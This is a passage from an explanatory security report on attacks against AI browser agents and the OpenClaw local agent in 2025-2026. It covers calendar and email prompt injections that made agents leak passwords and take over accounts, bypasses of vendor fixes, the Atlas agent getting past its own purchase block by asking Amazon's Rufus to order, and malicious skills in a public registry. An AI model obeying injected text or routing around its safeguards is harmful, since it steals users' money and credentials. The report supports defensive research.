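Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, which is fair if accepting a meeting through Comet counts as ordinary use. It would not have affected someone who accepted the invitation without the agent. The researchers used two of their own Google accounts and a file of dummy passwords, so there was no real victim. They also point out that an attacker can refine the invitation on a test account until it works reliably, then send it to the target once. A low success rate on the first draft therefore doesn't mean the risk is low.

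Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity responded by adding a hard block to Comet's code that prevented the agent from opening local files, whatever the model produced, while still letting users open them in the browser. The company also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. The hard block is the stronger measure because it works even when an injection succeeds.

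Perplexity sent Zenity its first fix on 23 January 2026, but four days later Zenity got around it by writing the file's address in a different form. Perplexity patched the bypass on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed the repair two days later. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its browser research, reports a second bypass that used another form of address. Both bypasses suggest that Comet was looking for forbidden addresses. A rule that let the agent open only ordinary web addresses would probably have been harder to evade, because Perplexity would not have had to foresee every way of writing a local address.

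### The 1Password vault

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password so that Comet users could log in to sites more easily while the agent worked. To protect accounts from outsiders, 1Password requires both a password and a long Secret Key, which it cannot recover, to log in on a new device. But in the configuration Zenity tested, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically logged the browser in to the vault's web page.

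Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on 1Password describes another attack using a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent opened the vault's web page, found a saved login, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers in a web address. In a second demonstration, the agent changed the 1Password account's password to one the researchers had chosen and sent them the account's email address and Secret Key. The user saw only that Comet had dealt with the meeting.

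A credential store should keep passwords hidden from the agent, but 1Password did not, because the agent could open a page designed to show users their passwords.

The attack required the extension to be installed and unlocked. A second login factor on the 1Password account, or a company login system that requires an administrator to approve password changes, would have kept the attacker out even after the password change. Neither would have stopped the agent from reading and sending individual passwords.

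Zenity told both companies on 3 November. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its own product had no vulnerability, and it placed the root cause in Comet, according to Zenity's statement of March 2026. It nevertheless published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and offered two protections:

- Users can turn off automatic login to the vault's web page.
- Users can make the extension ask before it fills in a password. The question appears in a window that the agent cannot see.

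Zenity says the attack would have failed with both settings turned on, though this presumably assumes the user had not left the vault open in a tab. Both are off by default. In February, Perplexity added better detection of this kind of injection, more confirmation requests and a setting that blocks the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers the site setting the strongest of these because it doesn't rely on the model or on a user who may be tired of approving things, but the user has to add 1Password to the list of blocked sites.

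Anyone who installed Comet and 1Password and kept the default settings was therefore still exposed to a new version of the attack, although the stricter detection made the original one harder. Zenity ran its demonstration on its own vault and reported no theft from a real user.

### Rogue extensions and Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's extension had a flaw closer to the one SquareX described, but easier to exploit. LayerX, another browser security company, reported it as ClaudeBleed in May 2026, and it attracted wider attention in July.

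The Claude in Chrome extension accepts commands from Claude's website. LayerX found that it checked which site a command came from but not whether the site's own code had sent it. Other browser extensions can insert scripts into web pages, so a command from a script inserted into Claude's page would pass this check. A rogue extension could therefore give Claude commands as if they came from the user, read Gmail and Google Drive, and bypass Claude's requests for confirmation. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes the flaw.

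Once the user had installed both extensions, the attack needed "no user interaction," as LayerX puts it. LayerX says the rogue extension needed no special permissions, so Chrome's permission warnings at installation would not have alerted the user. LayerX's evidence is a demonstration with its own extension, not an attack on real users.

Anthropic issued a patch in May, but aicentral reports that it was bypassed within hours. Malwarebytes was still warning users on 15 July, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts the flaw among four attacks on AI agents that research teams presented within ten days that month. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described research in which malicious extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

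### PleaseFix at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented its largest set of findings at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It had tested Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge with Copilot, and found more than twenty security issues, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. The name PleaseFix alludes to ClickFix, in which attackers use a fake error message to trick a person into pasting a harmful command into their computer. In PleaseFix, attackers trick the agent rather than the person.

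Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* claims in its headline that a single email hijacked all five browsers. But Zenity used email against Claude in Chrome, and calendar invitations, links and web pages against the other four.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports an attack that used an email disguised as an invitation to coffee. The user asked Claude to summarise recent emails and did not have to open the message. Claude in Chrome includes a tool that runs scripts in whatever page is open, with the page's origin and the user's login. An attacker who controls the tool can therefore do on any site what cross-site scripting used to allow only on a site with a flaw. The researchers used it to copy the Gmail inbox and give an outside account editing rights to every file in the user's Google Drive. They also carried out the kind of password reset that threatened Anna, but on working services,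 taking over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts by requesting login or reset codes and reading them from the inbox.

Changing the Google password would not have undone the Drive sharing, because the attacker was now an authorised user of the files. With the Claude account, the attacker also got the user's earlier chats, uploaded files and access to any connected services.

Claude's "ask before acting" mode did not prevent the attack. The script tool could run without the user approving the site, which was enough to expose the inbox. The agent reached Google Drive after the user approved a plan that included it. Zenity advertises "zero human intervention" in its overview, but the user could have refused this plan. Few people would have, since a plan to read email and help with Drive looks reasonable.

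The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page made Atlas open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, asking them to sign up too. As with Radware's email worm, the attack would spread only if enough recipients also gave the link to a vulnerable agent. The researchers also got Atlas to arrange an Amazon purchase.

#### Programs on the user's own machine

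Some programs run a small web server meant only for use on the same computer, where a browser can reach it at the address localhost. Many of these servers require no password because their developers assume that only the computer's owner can reach them, but an attacker who controls a browser agent on that computer can reach them too.

Zenity reports that Comet freely opened localhost addresses. On the test machine, it reached Ollama, which runs language models locally, and Open WebUI, a web interface for Ollama. Through these, the researchers got a command line with full control of the computer. Chrome and Edge tried to keep their agents away from localhost, but the researchers got around both browsers' restrictions. Gemini gave them similar control through Jupyter, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, and Copilot corrupted a database through the database's administration page.

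Press accounts differ on the details. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Comet took over a PC about five seconds after receiving a malicious calendar invitation. It attributes this to Comet's access to local files, a problem Perplexity has since fixed. It also says the researchers could not get Gemini to tamper with local files. That probably refers to opening files directly, since code running in Jupyter can usually read and change files too. Zenity's account is the better guide to the localhost attacks, and it implies that blocking access to local files would not have stopped them. These attacks work only if the user is running one of these programs, which is common among software developers and rare among other people.

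#### False entries in the browser history

The remaining technique planted false entries in the browser's history. After one click by the user or the agent, a malicious website could add pages that the user had never visited, and the agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. In Zenity's tests, this led Gemini to delete running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, Copilot to leak the browsing history, and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries last until the user clears the history. They resemble the rules that ZombieAgent left in ChatGPT's memory, but an attacker can plant them without using a memory feature.

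### What the vendors answered

Of the five companies, only Google patched everything Zenity reported to it, according to SC Media, and it paid the researchers a $1,000 reward. The others said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew about them, or did not think them worth fixing. SC Media doesn't say which company gave which answer, so Microsoft's position is less clear than the rest.

Anthropic received Zenity's first report on 27 December 2025 and closed it a month later as "informative", a label for reports that a company does not think describe a flaw it must fix. The second report, which showed the account takeovers, was closed as a duplicate, and Anthropic then said the report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity says the weaknesses remained when it published in August.

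OpenAI received its report in January 2026. It acknowledged the findings, called prompt injection an area of active research and said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* says the Atlas attacks were still unpatched in August and had no easy patch because they relied on what the browser was built to do. OpenAI had already announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* directs users to its desktop app and a Chrome extension. The same kind of agent continues in those products, and OpenAI says it has extended Atlas's protections to them.

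These answers don't give a reliable ranking of the browsers. SC Media judged that Chrome with Gemini did best, while Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas's protections the most robust. In a separate test, LayerX presented the agent with a game that ended in copying passwords, and all six products were vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* reports that only OpenAI fixed the problem, that Anthropic's patch fell short and that Perplexity closed the report.

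Some vendors told Zenity that their agents were behaving as intended, and Zenity partly agrees. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Zenity's co-founder, calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bug bounty programmes have no obvious place for such a report, which may explain why Anthropic closed Zenity's. But a company can change a design. Perplexity stopped its Comet agent from opening local files, and users lost only that convenience. Removing an agent's ability to read one site and act in another is much harder, because people use browser agents for exactly that.

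The PleaseFix attacks were demonstrations, and none of Zenity's accounts identifies a real victim. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* says the research "did not confirm widespread exploitation", which does not rule out exploitation. A real attack would be hard for Gmail or WhatsApp to recognise because it would come from the user's own browser and login. But unlike ShadowLeak, it would send its requests from the user's computer, so an investigator with access to that computer would be more likely to find traces.

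## Cards and checkouts, 2025 to 2026

Browser agents can also spend their users' money. A thief may copy the card number and use it elsewhere, or the agent may use a valid card to buy something the user did not want. Cancelling the card stops the thief from using it again, but it doesn't recover goods already shipped to a stranger.

### A fake Walmart

In 2025, Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested whether an agent would give a card number to a fraudulent shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes how researchers built a fake Walmart shop with a single request to Lovable, a service that makes websites from written descriptions. They opened the shop in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The agent found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking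 for confirmation.

Comet bought from the fake shop in only some runs. In others, it refused because the site looked suspicious, or it asked the user to finish the checkout by hand. Guardio says it ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't report how many runs there were or how many ended in a purchase, so the test shows that Comet could fall for a fake shop but not how often it would. People also fall for fake shops, and the test did not compare Comet with human shoppers.

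The shop was an ordinary scam with no hidden instructions for the agent, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Google Safe Browsing, which warns Comet's users about known dangerous sites, did not block the shop. That isn't surprising, because Guardio had only just made it.

Guardio owned the shop, so nobody lost money. A real fraudster would have received the payment for the watch and a card number to use elsewhere.

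Guardio also emailed Comet from a new ProtonMail account, posing as a Wells Fargo investment manager. The email linked to a real, active phishing page. Comet opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. Because Comet handled the email, the user never saw the sender's address, which might have made them suspicious.

### The order that Rufus placed

In August 2026, as part of the PleaseFix research, Zenity demonstrated an attack that used the real Amazon site and involved no stolen card number. According to Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas*, it began like the WhatsApp attack, with a comment planted on X and a request to sign up for a newsletter. The researchers' website then sent ChatGPT Atlas to Amazon, where the user was logged in. Atlas put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own.

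Atlas then stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to click the button and failed. They concluded that OpenAI had written this limit into Atlas's code instead of leaving the decision to a model. So they had Atlas open Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, and ask it to order the contents of the cart. Rufus placed the order and told the customer that an Xbox would arrive on Monday.

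Rufus was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It had permission to place orders for the customer, and it treated a message from the customer's account as a request from the customer. Amazon says Rufus adds items to a cart that the customer can review before checking out, but in this case Atlas, not the customer, was looking at the cart.

OpenAI had blocked one button, but Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, could place the same order. A check by Amazon on the order itself would be harder to bypass. For example, Amazon could ask for confirmation on the customer's phone before sending anything to a new address, however the order was placed.

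Zenity says there is no patch, but OpenAI told WIRED that its update to Atlas addressed the issue, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*. Both could be right if the update made this attack harder but still let the agent follow instructions in a stranger's text. Neither company's account includes a retest.

### How a single-use card number works

Stripe, a payments company, runs a digital wallet called Link, which Meta's Muse uses to pay. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, and Link's FAQ for users describe the same sequence:

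1. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request. The request gives the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase.
2. Link shows the request to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey, or declines it.
3. After approval, Link reserves the amount on the user's real card or account and issues a new card number.
4. The agent enters the new number in the shop's payment form.
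5. The shop charges the new card, and Link charges the user for the final cost. Nobody can use the number for a second purchase.

If shipping or tax raises the price above the approved amount, the agent has to ask again.

At more than a million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse pays with the method the user has saved in Link and doesn't need a card number. At other shops, it uses single-use card numbers. Either way, the user approves the total in the chat, according to Stripe's announcement of the Muse integration.

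The agent never sees the user's real card number, but it must handle the single-use one. Stripe warns developers to save the card details to a file, because they could otherwise remain in the model's transcripts and the application's logs. A thief who found a number there could buy something with it only if it was unused and had not expired. In Stripe's sample response, the card stays valid for twelve hours after the agent's request.

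According to Link's FAQ, the user approves only the amount and remains responsible even if the agent buys a different product. The agent writes the description that the user reads, so an attacker who controls the agent can choose the wording. The guide's list of everything an agent can put in a spend request does not include a delivery address.

### Two protocols for agent purchases

Link's single-use numbers let an agent pay at shops that were built for people. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, instead defines messages that an agent and a shop's server exchange directly. In its original form, a purchase works as follows:

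1. The agent sends the shop the chosen items and the delivery address.
2. The shop replies with the price, tax and delivery options.
3. The user sees the order and confirms it.
4. A payment company issues a token for the user's card. Only this shop can charge it, up to a maximum amount and before a set time.
5. The agent passes the token to the shop, which charges it and accepts the order.

OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, a buy button in ChatGPT. Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of AI, told Modern Retail (2025) that shoppers would probably hand more control to agents as the models improved. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, "at least for now", according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Link can still issue Stripe's tokens to agents for sellers that accept them.

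Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, is meant to leave proof of what the user agreed to in the form of mandates, which are records that the user signs cryptographically. The user's device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

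In the original design, the shop prepares a cart mandate that lists the goods, the price and the destination, and the user signs it on their own device. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for under $200 when sales open. The agent can then buy anything that meets those terms. The bank and the card network receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

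A signature proves that the user's key signed the record, but not that the user read it. The scheme also depends on keeping the agent away from the key. Comet could use 1Password's vault page as the owner would. An agent that could operate the signing screen the same way could approve its own purchases.

### A $200 limit, a stolen number and a hijacked agent

Suppose Anna, from the earlier invented case, approves $120 for headphones, and her agent buys them with a single-use card number. If a thief later steals the number from the shop, the thief can't buy anything with it because it has already been used. With an ordinary card number, the thief could keep buying things until Anna or her bank noticed.

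If the thief had stolen the number before the shop charged it, they could have spent up to $120 once. Stripe calls the card "scoped to the approved purchase", which suggests that Link would also refuse a charge from a different seller. The developer guide doesn't explain how Link checks this.

Suppose Anna asks for a coffee machine, and a malicious web page makes the agent order one for $180 to the attacker's address. The order is below her limit, and the single-use number is new and valid. Link's approval request shows $180 for a coffee machine, which is what she wanted, but doesn't show the address. She approves it and loses $180. If she had only asked for a summary of the news, the same request would probably have made her suspicious.

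The limit caps only the loss on each order. Five approved orders of $180 would cost Anna $900. A total budget of $200 would leave $20 after the first order and stop the second. Link's website says users can approve a budget and let the agent handle the rest, although the FAQ says that every purchase needs biometric approval. If Anna approved a budget and the agent asked her nothing further, she would not see the request for $180.

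In Google's scheme, if the agent changes the delivery address after Anna has signed the cart, the signature no longer matches and the shop can reject the order. If the attacker's address is already in the cart, Anna has to notice it before she signs. An intent mandate for any coffee machine under $200 would allow the order unless the mandate also specified the delivery address.

| Payment method | Thief copies the number or token after the purchase | Hijacked agent orders $180 of goods to the attacker's address |
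|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card saved in the browser | Thief can keep buying until someone cancels the card | Not stopped |
| Card saved in the shop's account, as in the Atlas case | Agent never handles a number | Not stopped, unless the shop checks the new address |
| Link single-use number | Stopped | Stopped only if the user declines the request |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Of little use, because only the named shop can charge it | Stopped only if the user notices the address before confirming |
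| Agent Payments Protocol, user signs the cart | Mandate does not authorise a different purchase | Stopped if the address changes after signing, otherwise only if the user notices |
| Agent Payments Protocol, user signs in advance | Depends on the payment method used | Stopped only if the mandate fixes the address |

A fixed delivery address would do more to prevent the second loss than any of these payment credentials. Link already stores users' addresses, and Stripe tells agents in its guide to use the default one unless the customer picks another, but a hijacked agent can ignore that instruction. If the shop refused to send Anna's order anywhere else, the coffee machine would arrive at her home. An attacker could still order a gift card or a download, since these need only an email address.

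### Who pays

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 20 October, put the cost of a hijacked agent on the user. By connecting an agent, the user authorises its transactions "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". The same clause covers bugs, hallucinations and purchases that differ from the user's instructions, with an exception only for Stripe's own technical failures. Link protects US consumers against unauthorised transactions, but the terms exclude purchases made by a connected agent.

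An older Link help page describes slightly more generous terms. Users may get a refund if they believe a charge was unauthorised or fraudulent, if Link processed it without their biometric approval, or if it came after they disconnected the agent. They must apply within 120 days, and Link pays at most $500 per transaction. Link won't consider a claim that the agent bought something the user didn't intend, and refers the user to the agent's maker. Anna would call her coffee machine order fraud, but Link could call it an unintended purchase that she approved. Someone who lost money to a stolen single-use number would have a better case.

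Anna could also dispute the charge with her bank, a right mentioned on the help page. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Whether a use counts as unauthorised depends on whether the person using the card had actual or apparent authority from the cardholder, and on whether the cardholder benefited. Anna got no benefit, but she did connect the agent and approve the amount, so the bank might reject her dispute. Stripe's terms can't settle whether the charge was unauthorised, because they are an agreement between her and Stripe. They do complicate the dispute, because Stripe sometimes pays the shop through a separate payment method and has the user reimburse it. The user then also loses their own card's offers, benefits and rewards.

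#### What Link's purchase protection covers

Meta advertises Muse as the first AI agent with Link's purchase protections. These are insurance, which Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) limits to US residents and eligible purchases. For purchases through Muse, Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits per claim:

- $500 for damage, loss or theft
- $250 for returns without a fee
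- $500 if the price drops
- $1,000 under a refund guarantee

These protections mainly cover problems with goods the user meant to buy. Theft cover ordinarily applies to something stolen from the buyer, and Anna never had the coffee machine. The refund guarantee looks more promising, but Meta calls it a "return guarantee", which suggests she would need to have something to return. Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?* also lists jewellery, used goods and custom orders among the exclusions. Stripe accepts no obligation to pay if the insurer refuses a claim, and it can end the programme at any time.

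Anna would therefore probably lose the $180 unless the shop stopped the delivery, her bank reversed the charge or the agent's maker agreed to compensate her.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it within two weeks. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. Customers who tried to shop there through Muse saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use.

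Amazon blocked Meta's AI shopper, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. It said that Meta had not asked permission, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a user told it to.

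Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* contrasts this with Meta's claim that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. But the two companies' statements about passwords are compatible, because Meta says it stores credentials securely and lets Muse use them without seeing them. Secure storage makes theft harder, but it wouldn't prevent an order like the one Atlas placed through Rufus, since Atlas only needed a logged-in account.

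The Atlas case also gives Amazon a reasonable argument for wanting agents to identify themselves. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm a new address, or have its own assistant refuse the request. Amazon evidently could recognise Muse well enough to block it, but a hijacked agent that passed as the customer would not trigger such checks.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's advertising business would bring in almost $70 billion that year from ads that shoppers click while searching. An agent that goes straight to a product gives Amazon less chance to show those ads. Amazon has also built its own agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites. Amazon says this tool identifies itself and brands can opt out, which is what it wants from Meta. Walmart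 was more open, agreeing in October 2025 to let shoppers buy its products in ChatGPT.

Amazon had also acted against Perplexity's Comet. Digital Trends reports that a recent court ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, although Amazon could still bring claims based on its terms of service. Amazon said it was talking directly with Meta and declined to comment on possible legal action.

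## OpenClaw and agents on the user's own computer, January to April 2026

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files and run commands. One flaw can therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine, and a fix protects users only once they install the new version. ChatGPT, by contrast, reads a user's mail from OpenAI's servers, and Comet's agent works through a browser. Like OpenClaw, other agents, including Muse, put software on the user's computer, and Muse's Mac app had a flaw in September 2026.

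Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its release to November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot. The Stack reports that it became Moltbot after a request from Anthropic, whose model is called Claude. It became OpenClaw around the end of January 2026.

By then OpenClaw was spreading fast. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it gained 85,000 stars in about a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star the projects they like. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* put the count at 200,000 in mid-February, when Steinberger joined OpenAI. Stars measure attention better than use. Fort also writes that millions of people run OpenClaw, but this is hard to check because most copies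 are on private computers.

### How the parts fit together

The central part is the gateway, a process that runs in the background. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that it checks who is connecting, manages conversations, stores settings and directs the agent. Several other parts work with it:

- The Control UI is a web page from which the user operates the gateway.
- Chat channels let the user write to the agent from apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage, Slack, Discord and Signal.
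- Nodes are connected devices, such as a phone or a second computer. Each one offers the gateway certain abilities, such as running commands, using the camera or reading contacts.
- Skills are add-ons, each consisting of a file of written instructions and any scripts that the file refers to. Users can download skills from ClawHub, a public registry.

If Anna, from the earlier hypothetical case, asks her agent on WhatsApp to move a dental appointment, the gateway receives the message and passes it to a language model. The gateway then carries out the model's tool calls and replies to her. The model is often a commercial one on a company's servers, so Anna's data may leave her home even if she runs OpenClaw there.

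OpenClaw remembers facts about its user between conversations. It also needs the user's keys and tokens to reach their accounts. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found these stored as plain text in a folder in the user's home directory.

Like the other agents, OpenClaw is vulnerable to prompt injection. According to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, attackers can get instructions to the agent through web search results, messages and skills written by other people. But the best-documented failures of early 2026 were in the ordinary software around the model.

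### A link that gave away the token

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from localhost, the user's own computer. But the user's browser is also on that computer, and it routinely runs scripts from untrusted websites.

The same-origin policy doesn't fully protect the gateway. It covers ordinary web requests, but the gateway uses WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a page and a server. A browser lets any page open a WebSocket to any address, including localhost. The browser sends the server the address of the site the page came from, and the server has to refuse connections from untrusted sites.

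The first serious flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-25253, was in the Control UI. GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, explains that a link to the Control UI could include the address of a gateway. The page accepted that address without checking it, connected immediately and sent the gateway token saved in the browser. The maintainers had assumed that the address came from the user, but an attacker could write a link containing their own server's address.

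An attacker outside the user's computer can do little with a stolen token if the gateway listens only on localhost. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how a researcher got around this restriction with a second flaw. The gateway didn't check which site a WebSocket connection came from, so a malicious page in the victim's browser could connect to it and log in with the token.

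OpenClaw had two safeguards that might have limited the damage. By default it asked the user before running dangerous commands, and users could choose to run commands in a container, a type of sandbox. But the stolen token carried administrator rights, which were enough to turn off both. After the user visited a single web page, the researcher could run any command on the user's computer without finding a flaw in the sandbox.

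The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which came out on 30 January according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The advisory followed on 2 February. Users must now confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it. Updating doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst tells users who suspect a leak to replace their token. The attack was a demonstration, and neither depthfirst nor the advisory mentions a victim.

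### A password guessed from a web page

On 26 February, Oasis Security published another way for a website to take over the gateway through the visitor's browser. This one didn't need a stolen token. It combined three exceptions that the gateway made for local connections:

1. For some types of client, the gateway didn't check which site a WebSocket connection came from, so a script on a malicious page could connect.
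2. The gateway limited password guesses from elsewhere but not from localhost. The script could try hundreds of passwords a second, and the gateway did not log the failures.
3. A new device normally needed the user's approval. The gateway approved devices on localhost automatically, so the script could register as a trusted device once it had the password.

The attacker could then give the agent orders, read its logs and run commands on any connected device that allowed them. Each exception would be reasonable if only the owner's programs connected from localhost, but a website's script also connects from there because it runs in the owner's browser.

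Oasis calls OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable" to any website the user visits. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the attack works only if the gateway uses a password and the attacker guesses it. The maintainers' description is more accurate. A gateway can use a long random token instead of a password, and such a token is practically impossible to guess. At 500 guesses a second, a script can try 100,000 common passwords in 200 seconds, but trying all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight lowercase letters would take 13 years, and the victim would have to keep the page open. Oasis is right, though, that people who choose their own passwords often choose common ones.

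The maintainers had a fix within 24 hours of the report. Version 2026.2.25 removed all three exceptions for connections from web pages. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, released on 26 February, but the advisory names 2026.2.25. The advisory also lists 2026.2.24 as the newest published version on 26 February, so users probably couldn't install the fix before that day.

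Oasis tested the attack with its own code and reports no attack on a real user. The attack went from a web page to the local gateway over a WebSocket, as did the one depthfirst had described less than four weeks earlier. The January fix made the Control UI require confirmation before sending the token to a new address, but it did not stop a script from guessing the password.

### Who may approve a new device

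The third flaw, CVE-2026-33579, concerned which permissions a user with limited rights could grant. When a new device tries to join a gateway, it requests certain permissions, and someone with pairing rights approves or refuses. The gateway should let people grant only permissions they hold themselves.

OpenClaw's core code had a check to stop people from approving devices with more permissions than they held themselves. But GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) explains that one command for approving devices didn't pass the approver's permissions to the core code. As a result, someone who could pair devices but wasn't an administrator could give full administrator rights to a device, including one of their own. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, because the gateway used its own authority to grant rights that the person asking had no right to give.

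Version 2026.3.28 passes the approver's permissions to the check. The advisory, published on 31 March, rates the flaw critical, which makes sense for a gateway that several people share. If Anna is the only user of her gateway, an attacker would first have to get pairing rights some other way. A security lab reported the flaw, and the advisory doesn't mention any attacks.

According to the advisory's title, the command had "reopened" the problem, which also recurred elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes the same missing comparison in node approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026), published on 9 April, describes how the gateway let users with general write permission approve nodes. It should have required pairing rights, and also administrator rights for nodes that can run commands. At the end of May, GCVE (2026) listed a flaw that could give a node more authority than intended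 when it reconnected. The maintainers fixed each flaw, but OpenClaw had several routes to approval, and fixing one did not fix the others.

### The skill with the fake download count

In January, before any of these disclosures, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested how easily a stranger could get code onto OpenClaw users' machines. According to 404 Media, he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions as Elon Musk would. People who used it saw a message that he had hacked them harmlessly.

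The registry showed each skill's download count, which users treated as a sign of safety. O'Reilly wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to his own skill, making it the top skill on the chart. Paubox reports that 16 developers in seven countries actually downloaded it within eight hours, after which O'Reilly ended the experiment. Tech Brew's report that thousands of people downloaded it within days probably relies on the inflated count. His point was that an attacker can exploit the trust users already have in a registry or a developer.

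### Malicious skills in the registry

Criminals soon used the registry too. Koi, a security company, audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. Some were disguised as tools for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 included instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and other secrets. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

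This resembles ClickFix, the trick that gave Zenity's PleaseFix its name. The user installs the malware by following what look like setup instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the language model or find a bug. A sandbox around the agent doesn't help if the user runs the malware outside it.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes skills that required a fake companion tool called AuthTool. On Macs, AuthTool installed password-stealing malware from the NovaStealer family, and Windows users received malware in a password-protected archive. The malware looked for API keys, cryptocurrency wallet keys, browser passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys used to log in to servers, and the contents of Keychain, the Mac's password store. OpenClaw's developers admitted they could not review the large number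 of skills people submitted.

A skill can also do harm without installing a separate program. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, points out that skills aren't isolated from the agent's permissions, so a skill can use every account the agent is logged in to. According to Palo Alto Networks, a skill's instructions can end up in the agent's memory. They could presumably remain there after the skill is removed, much as ZombieAgent's rules persisted in ChatGPT after the conversation ended.

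OpenSourceMalware (2026) updated its early report on 2 and 3 February because more malicious skills had appeared. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, some of them posing as security scanners. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks. Its figure may be higher because it analysed different skills or defined "malicious" more broadly.

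Unlike the three gateway takeovers, ClawHavoc was an attack on real users. Its skills were in a public registry and delivered working malware. The researchers counted the skills, but that count doesn't show how many people ran the malware or what they lost. Download numbers would be a poor measure of either, as O'Reilly had just shown.

On 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, began analysing OpenClaw skills. A language model reads the whole skill, including its scripts, and summarises what the skill does, for example whether it fetches and runs outside code. This kind of scan can catch a skill whose behaviour differs from its description. It is weaker against a skill that only points to an innocent-looking website, because the owner can change the site after the scan. The model also reads text written by the attacker, which could mislead it.

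False alarms were common too. OpenClaw says in a post on its website that its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and that about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

### Gateways open to the internet

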